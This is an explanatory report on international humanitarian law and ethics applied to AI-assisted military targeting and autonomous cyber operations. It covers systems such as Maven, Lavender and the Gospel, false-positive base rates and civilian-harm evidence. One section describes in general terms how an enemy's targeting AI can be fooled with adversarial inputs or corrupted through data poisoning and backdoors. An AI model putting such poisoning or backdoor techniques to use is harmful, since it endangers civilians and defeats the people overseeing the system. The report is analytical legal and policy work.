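# Ethical limits on automated targeting and machine-speed exploitation of enemy systems in war

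## The law and ethics of attack, and two kinds of automation

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets, and they are developing other software to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computers. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to both, although states agreed its main rules on attack in the 1970s, long before either existed in its present form. The dispute is over whether people can still carry out an attacker's duties when software does much of the work at high speed.

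Two hypothetical cases show how automation in attack can differ. In the first, a program that combines drone video, phone locations and intercepted messages adds a four-storey building to a list of proposed targets and labels it a command post. An officer has a few minutes to decide whether to attack it, based on the entry and a summary of the data behind it. In the second, a program already inside an enemy network finds a flaw in the computer that an air-defence battery uses to identify aircraft, and disables that computer seconds later. Nobody on the attacking side reviewed this step or checked whether the computer also tracked civilian flights.

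### What an attacker has to do

Most of the rules appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers now widely read this to include acts with foreseeable violent effects, even if nobody fires a shot, but they disagree about when interference with a computer qualifies. The classification matters because the most detailed duties apply only to attacks.

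Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, applies the same two conditions to civilian infrastructure. The four-storey building meets both while a command staff works in it but may not a week after the staff has left, so an entry on a target list can become out of date. The air-defence computer easily meets both. It can still be a lawful target if it also tracks civilian flights, but any assessment of civilian harm must then include the danger to those flights.

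Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The drafters were mainly thinking of bombardment, but the wording also fits code that copies itself between machines.

In case of doubt, Article 50 requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian. Article 52 is narrower. It presumes that a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, stress how limited both rules are in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on Articles of War, the academy's law-of-war blog. Both rules apply only when there is doubt. Article 52 leaves out transport and communications installations,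 and it covers only how a place is used, so a building can still be a military target because of its location or what the enemy intends for it. Britain requires "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual lets a commander weigh the doubt against the consequences of holding fire. If the four-storey building is a block of flats, the presumption protects it. But the treaty gives no percentage, so a program's score of 80 per cent does not settle whether legal doubt remains.

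The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is judged by what could be expected when the commander ordered it, so a strike may be lawful even if it causes civilian deaths nobody could have foreseen, and may be unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. The rule also gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, which makes it the hardest of the duties to write into a program.

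Article 57, which sets out the duty to take precautions in attack, is the most procedural of the rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. This duty assumes that a person or mechanism can still stop the attack.

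Article 57 opens with a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so it covers the program that disabled the air-defence computer even if a lawyer concludes that the program carried out no attack. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, explains that more care is due as the risk to civilians rises. Article 58 requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and to protect the civilians under their control. A defender's breach does not release the attacker, because Article 51 keeps each side's duties to civilians in force whatever the other side has done.

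### Which states the rules bind

The Protocol had 174 parties in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024). The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of the states with the most advanced military software are therefore not parties.

Customary law closes much of the gap because it binds states that never joined a treaty. It arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. According to the ICRC's legal casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in custom as well as in the Protocol, both for wars between states and for wars that involve armed groups. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a centre on IHL, traces the duty of precaution to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law.

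The rule on doubt has the weakest basis in customary law. Until 2023 the US Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, and warned that such a presumption would encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The 2023 revision instead requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. When it announced the update, the Department of Defense said such decisions depend on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. Nasu and Watts, in their Articles of War post, call the customary status of the presumption "unsettled". They also object that the new wording goes further than the treaty, because it applies before any doubt has arisen, and that it could make soldiers hesitate under fire.

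The worry about hesitation has some merit for an infantryman in a street, but much less for software that compiles a target list days ahead. Somebody has to choose in advance what label the program assigns when the data is mixed, and a cautious default would not delay any split-second decision.

### The moral ideas behind the rules

Civilian immunity rests on the claim that soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because those soldiers threaten them. Civilians who take no part in the fighting pose no such threat and have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed.

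Yet almost every war kills civilians, so the principle needs a second one alongside it. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, distinguishes harm a person intends from harm they only foresee. A pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some neighbours will die, may act permissibly if the deaths are neither the aim nor the means and the good at stake is great enough. The doctrine does not permit bombing the neighbours to break the country's morale, even if the same number die. Article 51 draws roughly the same distinction. It forbids outright making civilians the object of attack, and it limits incidental harm by proportionality.

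The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought this was too lenient on soldiers. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that besides not intending civilian deaths, soldiers must try to reduce the deaths they foresee and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. One of the book's examples comes from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. While clearing a village, the soldier's unit shouted into the cellars before throwing in grenades, in case families were sheltering there. The warning gave up surprise and exposed the soldiers to fire from below. Walzer thought the duty to accept risk ends roughly where more risk would doom the operation or make losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

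Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli philosopher and an Israeli general, rejected even this in 2005, arguing that a state owes more to its own soldiers, who are citizens in uniform, than to civilians outside its control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with enemy civilians as they would with their own. Article 57 does not settle the disagreement, because "feasible" does not specify how much danger an attacker must accept.

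Automation changes what an attacker gives up by checking a target. An officer approving a target at a screen runs no bodily risk by checking it again, but the check takes time, and the delay may lose the target or endanger troops elsewhere who need the strike. Walzer's demand is easier to meet at a screen than in the village. It also conflicts with the usual reason for buying the software, which is to save time.

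### Where software enters the targeting cycle

Military manuals divide targeting into different sets of steps, which Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. First, commanders set the aims, such as breaking up the enemy's chain of command. Second, staff identify targets, compile lists and choose suitable weapons. The four-storey building is added to the list in this phase. Third, a crew locates the target and strikes it. Fourth, analysts assess the result. In real operations, staff return to earlier phases and run some at the same time. Legal duties also apply throughout the cycle. Verification starts when staff build the list, and the duty to cancel lasts until the weapon lands, if anyone can still divert it.

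A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date such software to the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that experts had written by hand; developers now train much of it on data instead. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir. The product combines satellite, radar and other feeds, tracks objects in them and answers questions in plain English.

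According to Blanchard and Bruun, such software can in principle be used in every phase of targeting, though using it to set overall aims is still mostly an aspiration. Armed forces reportedly already use it to nominate and prioritise targets, such as by flagging a person whose pattern of life resembles that of known suspects. It can also track a target during the strike phase. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

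An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. It operates only in the strike phase. People decide beforehand what type of object it may hit, and the weapon then strikes whatever its sensors match to that type. It does not have to contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

The two kinds of automation differ in how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon produces a false positive, labelling a civilian as a combatant, it strikes that civilian unless something intervenes. The same false label from a decision-support system does no harm until a person accepts it and acts on it. Preventing harm then depends on whether that person checks the label, which is less likely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

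Which of the two kinds a system belongs to can also depend on its settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, the system selects a target and a human operator engages it; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Israel's Habsora, or "Gospel", reportedly recommends targets from merged intelligence. A human still gives formal authorisation, but Israel has reportedly organised the work to move very quickly from recommendation to strike. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use Israel's reported practice since October 2023 to argue that such tools should not be treated as harmless aids, because software that identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

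In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. Wood and colleagues want people to name the particular system they are discussing, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. For example, automation bias is a serious objection to a tool that recommends targets to an analyst, but it hardly applies to a missile that nobody supervises after launch.

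### Deceiving, corrupting and hacking an enemy's AI

An enemy's targeting software can itself be a target. This report calls the side that operates the software the deployer and the side that acts against it the interfering party. The interfering party can act in three broad ways.

An attacker can deceive the system without changing its software by using an adversarial input, which is an object, pattern or signal designed to make the system misread what it senses. An attacker can also corrupt the system by tampering with what it learns. Data poisoning alters the training data so that the software later behaves wrongly, and a backdoor is a hidden response that only a chosen trigger sets off. Finally, an attacker can hack the system by entering the computer or network to copy, change or disable something, as in the air-defence case. These methods can be combined. For example, an intruder may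 break into a network to poison the data stored there.

Decoys, poisoned models and hacks differ in how well the people using them can foresee the results. A battlefield decoy works at a known place for a limited time. A poisoned model may fail years later, in a town its saboteurs never considered, and if it misdirects a missile, the missile may kill civilians. A hack takes effect at once but can spread to civilian systems on the same network.

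Deception as such is lawful. Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses, such as camouflage and decoys, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the adversary's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it, for example by posing as a civilian. The definition refers to leading an adversary to "believe" something, and the drafters plainly meant a human adversary. It is debatable how the article applies when only a classifier is fooled.

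Speed matters most in hacking. An autonomous cyber capability carries out tasks in enemy or friendly networks without real-time human control, and may run at machine speed, too fast for a person to review each step. *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026), published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the ICRC argued at the United Nations in July 2026 that existing IHL covers cyber operations involving AI, and that states should consider whether autonomous cyber capabilities need further limits.

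### Why the duties fall on people

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Some parties declared on joining the treaty that certain of its duties bind only commanders above a given level, which makes sense only if the duties fall on people in a chain of command. Blanchard and Bruun report that states have since affirmed, for new technology, that humans are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. There is also a practical reason to hold humans responsible, since the law works by training people, giving them orders and punishing them for crimes, and these methods don't work on a program.

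Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a machine that could do the analysis as well as a human would satisfy the rule. The broader view among states is that people may rely on software to inform and carry out their judgements, but only while they can reasonably foresee and control its effects. Under both positions, somebody must answer for the choice to rely on the machine. They differ over cases in which the machine's analysis is good but no person has looked at the particular target.

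Under the broader view, human judgement comes at a different moment for each kind of system. The user of an autonomous weapon judges before activating it, and that judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The same should apply to whoever releases an autonomous cyber capability into a network, usually with a poorer picture of what the network connects to. The user of a decision-support system judges at the moment of approval, relying on an output they may be unable to explain. Tracing blame afterwards is difficult in all these cases because the software can be opaque, and because designers, data suppliers, commanders and operators will each have shaped the result.

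Article 36 requires states to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review, but it is less certain that decision-support software does. The ICRC has argued, as Blanchard and Bruun note, that the obligation covers software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use their weapons, but states have yet to address the question systematically. Under a narrow reading of Article 36, a military could skip the review for a program that nominates thousands of targets, even though it would have to review a new missile.

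## How software identifies targets and how it errs

Targeting software uses data such as pixels, radio signals and phone records to classify people and objects, for example to label a truck as a missile launcher or a man as a member of an armed group. It works in several steps, and an error at any of them can reach the officer who decides on the strike. The number of errors depends both on the software and on how rare real targets are among the people or objects it examines.

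### From sensor data to a recommendation

The best-documented system for finding objects is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, illustrates the problem by citing the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir then became the main contractor and built the platform. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

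Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to CSIS. The number has grown since. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents often come in incompatible formats. Maven brings them onto one map, so that a radar return and a video image of the same truck appear in the same place. This step, called fusion, can strengthen a correct finding, but it can also make a wrong one look well supported. For example, two intelligence reports from the same mistaken informant may look like independent confirmation. A record can also be out of date, which is the leading explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

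Computer-vision models then search the images for objects. Developers train these models on pictures that people have labelled, and a single model may need 10,000 pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The model learns which arrangements of pixels go with labels such as "person" or "vehicle". For each new image, it computes a score for each possible object and reports only those that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Maven displays detections in yellow boxes, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels.

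The last steps are ranking targets and recommending how to strike them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. For a chosen target, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. A high rank indicates how valuable a target would be if its label is right, but an officer who sees an entry at the top of the list could easily mistake its rank for evidence that the label is right.

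Some targets skip the detection step. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the US military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while Central Command keeps lists of fixed sites, compiled by people over decades.

### Scoring people in Gaza

A computer-vision model labels what a camera can see. The Israeli software known as Lavender reportedly has the harder task of inferring from records whether a person belongs to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. Israel disputes the account. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the account to work through the legal problems without assuming that it is accurate.

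According to the officers, the military trained Lavender on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then looked for the same characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Reported characteristics included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Anyone above a chosen rating became a proposed target, and at one stage the list held 37,000 people. The officers told Abraham that a manual check of several hundred names had found the list about 90 per cent accurate. After that, reviewers reportedly checked only whether each person was male, and one officer said this took 20 seconds.

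The Gospel reportedly nominates buildings and other structures as targets. According to Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, an analyst decides whether the object qualifies, and a more senior officer can then confirm the strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly sends alerts when a listed person arrives home.

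The Israeli military replied in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could describe software that links records and ranks people by them, but they conflict over whether analysts examined each person independently. Outsiders cannot settle that question while the ratings and strike files remain secret.

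### Where a false positive can arise

Wolf divides target verification into three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, because care at one stage is worth little if the attacker is careless at the next.

Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects the law allows a force to attack. A commander may do this for a single bridge or for a whole category, such as active members of a particular armed group. A false positive at this stage can expose an entire category of civilians to attack. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender or similar software played a substantial part in such decisions, but software can reproduce a human mistake. One of Abraham's sources said that the people who trained Lavender had included data on employees of Hamas's internal security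 ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. If the source is right about both the training data and the employees' legal status, the model learned to identify civilians as targets, and improving its accuracy would only have made it do so more reliably.

Classification sorts individuals into or out of the category. Sometimes the software can look for the conduct that makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. More often it has to use a proxy, a feature that tends to go with that conduct or status. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies, but frequent changes of phone are a poor one, because people in a war zone lose phones and flee their homes. A developer can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's made-up illustration, someone who shows all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent probability of being a target,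 but for someone who shows nine the probability may be only 75 or 80 per cent.

A false positive occurs when a civilian's data resembles a fighter's. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A militant's brother, for example, can be flagged because he talks to many of the same people as the militant. Wolf warns that skewed training data can also cause errors. If most of the known fighters come from one ethnic group and most of the known civilians from another, the model may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. It will then fail badly in a town where the civilians also belong to the first group.

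After listing a person, the attacker has to locate them and confirm their identity. A false positive at this stage means striking someone else, or a house the target has left. Wolf cites NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, when planners mistook the embassy for another building. Some features, such as a face, belong to the person, but a phone is again only a proxy, and a cousin may be carrying it. One of Abraham's sources described bombing houses after the target had left, so that the strikes killed only the family.

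A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform can classify and locate them at a glance. Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" reportedly split this into two steps that may happen weeks apart and rely on different data. Each step has its own error rate, and a person approving the strike would need to know both.

### A matching pattern and a lawful target

Even a correct classification may not settle whether a person can lawfully be attacked. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A program that scores membership in an armed group would still correctly identify a surrendering fighter as a member, even though soldiers may not shoot that fighter.

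Surrender may be visible if the sensors are good enough, and developers could train a model to recognise raised hands or a white flag. Injury is harder to recognise. A wounded man remains a lawful target while he is still firing but not once he is unconscious, and from above an unconscious man lying beside a rifle may look like a sniper. A rating built from months of phone records would not change when its subject loses consciousness, so somebody has to check again just before the strike.

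Whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities depends on what they are doing at a particular time. The ICRC's 2009 guidance requires an act that is likely to cause a certain kind of harm, a direct causal link between the act and the harm, and the purpose of supporting one side against the other. A farmer digging an irrigation channel and a man burying a bomb may make the same movements. On the ICRC's view, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position is a lawful target during the trip, but not while delivering flour in the same truck the next morning. Lawyers disagree about who counts as a member of an armed group. The ICRC would let an attacker target members at any time only if their continuous function is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view of membership. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a software score for "member of Hamas" is enough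 to justify an attack.

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson recalls that Microsoft, one of the suppliers for early versions of Maven, found it too hard to distinguish between kinds of people and settled for two labels, "people" and "vehicles". An object might fill only three pixels. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the algorithms could not.

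A 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha shows how much can depend on the decisions that follow a correct detection. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. As the journalist Namir Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost an arm and both friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

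If this account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. A test that compares Maven's labels with the objects in the picture would count Barisha as a success.

### Why rare targets produce many false positives

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce a list with many civilians on it. In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. If the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians, its list will contain 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. About 26 per cent of the 36,700 people on the list will be civilians, even though the software classified 99 per cent of civilians correctly. These numbers are invented, and the list's total is close to the figure reported for Lavender only by coincidence.

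The reason is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. There are 32 civilians for every fighter, so even a small fraction of the civilians is a large number of people. If only 3,000 of the million adults were fighters, the same software would flag 2,700 of them and 9,970 civilians, and nearly 79 per cent of the list would be civilian. Software that performed well in an armed group's stronghold could be much more dangerous in a quiet district, even if its error rates stayed the same.

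A claim of "90 per cent accuracy" therefore needs a definition. In the example, the software finds 90 per cent of fighters, but only 74 per cent of the people on its list are fighters. The figure that officers reportedly gave for Lavender came from a sample of flagged people, so it measures the share of listed people who were militants. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed, even by the officers' own standard for who counted as a militant.

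When software gives each person a score, the threshold for flagging people determines how many it flags and how its errors divide between people wrongly flagged and targets missed. This table shows three possible thresholds for the same hypothetical population.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of the list | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29,100 (97%) | 29,100 (3%) | 50% | 900 |
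| Middle | 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 26% | 3,000 |
| High | 18,000 (60%) | 970 (0.1%) | 5% | 12,000 |

Raising the threshold from low to middle removes 19,400 civilians from the list and misses 2,100 more fighters, or about nine civilians removed for each additional fighter missed. Raising it from middle to high removes another 8,730 civilians but misses 9,000 more fighters, a ratio of roughly one to one. A commander can lengthen the list at any time by lowering the threshold, without any new intelligence. Abraham's sources said the number of people Lavender marked did vary with where the military set the threshold.

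Wolf treats this choice as part of the legal duty to verify. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, which includes missed fighters. The attacker should therefore measure the false-positive rate before using the system, because it cannot weigh a benefit of unknown size. Wolf also thinks an extremely high rate, if human checks do not correct it, could make the whole method indiscriminate and so unlawful, whatever the military gain.

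A human check helps only to the extent that it catches the errors the software makes. Suppose that women made up half of the 9,700 civilians at the middle setting and that all the fighters were men. Checking that each target is male would remove 4,850 civilians and leave 4,850 civilian men on a list of 31,850, or about 15 per cent. If the alert that a target has come home is also right nine times in ten, whether or not the target is a fighter, a real fighter would be at the address in only about 76 per cent of strikes. These figures exclude family and neighbours in the building, whose deaths the attacker may have foreseen but which do not count as classifier errors.

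### How accurate Maven has been

The first Maven models often misidentified objects. The Economist's review of Manson's book reports that they labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan the next year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

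By 2024 the models had improved but were still less accurate than people. In figures published that year, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Developers have since revised the software, so these figures are a poor guide to what US forces used in Iran in 2026. The figures also came from particular conditions, and accuracy varies with terrain. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy could drop below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq, where weather quickly changes the landscape.

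More recent information is mostly about output. CSIS's explainer gives the number of data sources and users, and reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. It also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rate to support this.

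The most useful newer figure is a count of false alarms. According to the Economist review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000. This is the same base-rate problem that arises with civilians, except that here the system wrongly flags things like fields and sheds. Analysts can dismiss most of these errors if they have time to look, but neither this figure nor a success rate for identifying tanks would show how many they miss.

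### Civilian harm in Somalia

Accuracy tests don't measure what happens to civilians once a force adopts such a system. Shabibi's study is a rare attempt to find out. Airwars published it in November 2026, together with a version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Manson's book had revealed that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. Airwars already had records of alleged US strikes in the country going back to 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

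Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, reports that strikes attributed to US forces rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Roughly one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 before December 2017 to 0.52 after. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so some 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is based on about nine incidents before and just over thirty after, and chance alone could easily produce a difference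 of that size.

A change in policy is the main rival explanation. In 2017 the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, reports that the Pentagon also moved approval of strikes away from the White House, let lower-ranking commanders authorise them, and reduced the certainty it required about civilian casualties. Any of these steps could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any software. A Pentagon investigation acknowledged that a 2018 strike killed a woman and a child (Pulitzer Center, 2023). The Americans who ordered it had mistaken the two for one adult man, an error that people can make without software.

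It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia used Maven. Kraus says that the special operators there found the first version useless and disconnected it, and only gradually came to use it, with a contractor's help. Maven was therefore disconnected for part of the "after" period, so it cannot have caused harm during that time.

The casualty data has its own limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so collection methods may have changed partway through the second period. The same page puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions at 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007. The two minimums in Shabibi's comparison add up to 104 in four years, which is more than the page's minimum for the whole campaign, presumably because the comparison also counts strikes with a weaker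 link to US forces.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and claims only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The data supports that claim. Maven may have found more targets and so led to more strikes, which was one of the project's aims, but looser rules alone would explain the data equally well.

### The claim that AI makes strikes more precise

Supporters of Maven have argued from the start that it would protect civilians, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to doing so. The argument has some merit, because people get tired, look at one part of the screen and overlook things, while software can process every pixel of every feed.

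The best evidence that software can spot bystanders faster than people can comes from a single video. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, but when the Maven team later ran its software on the same footage, it detected him in less than a second. A missile's flight can take less than 40 seconds, so detecting someone that much sooner could save a life. Kraus also describes a live raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

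Both cases involve detecting a person. They do not show that the software can tell a shepherd from a sentry, and Barisha also began with a successful detection. A single clip is also little evidence of how often the software would miss a shepherd, or whether a crew would pick out the right yellow box among several false ones. Some supporters rely on what might have happened. After a US drone strike conducted without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the project had not been delayed. That is possible, but nobody can test it.

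Even a real gain in precision might not reduce total harm. If software halved the number of civilians killed per strike and a force then carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. The extra strikes could still reduce harm overall if they shortened the war or replaced artillery barrages that kill more people, but showing this would also require evidence that a test of image recognition cannot provide.

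A fair comparison of strikes with and without AI would need the same rules of engagement, similar places and a careful count of civilian harm after each strike. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that it is difficult to establish without privileged access what role such software played in a given use of force. The US military may not know either. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked what part AI had played, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing"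 whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

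## Estimating civilian harm and judging whether it is excessive

Even if the software is right that the four-storey building contains a command post, attacking it would be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians were excessive compared with the military advantage. To decide this, the attacker has to make a forecast and a value judgement. The forecast is of how many civilians the strike would kill or injure and what civilian property it would damage, and a careful count afterwards can show that it was wrong. The value judgement is whether destroying the command post is worth that harm. Counting the dead cannot settle this, because lives and military advantage have no common unit.

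Software can help forecast civilian harm. People disagree about whether it can also help judge if that harm is excessive, and about whether a precise forecast makes commanders judge less carefully.

### How planners estimate harm

Armed forces call the forecast a collateral damage estimate. The American method is the best documented, although the trade publication Defense Daily notes that the current instructions are classified. In the 2015 version, which the Pentagon has released in part, analysts work through five questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties would the attack cause? Would that harm be excessive, and does a more senior officer need to decide?

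The analysis has up to five levels. At the first, analysts draw a zone around the target wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If the zone contains no civilian objects and the target raises no special concerns, they rate the risk "low" and stop. If it contains a house, they move to the next level, consider a narrower set of weapons and draw a smaller zone. By the fourth level they may require a fuse that sets off the bomb underground or inside the target, so that soil or walls absorb the fragments. Each restriction protects people nearby, but it leaves the attacker fewer options and can make the strike more likely to fail.

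The size of each zone is based on weapons tests, observations in combat and physics models. People outside it still face some risk. For the first three levels, the boundary is where someone standing in the open in a summer uniform has a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

If no permitted weapon brings the risk down to "low", analysts estimate casualties at the fifth level. They estimate how many people are in each affected building from its function and the time of day, using standard population densities unless they have better intelligence. When the target has both military and civilian uses, they count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have intelligence to the contrary.

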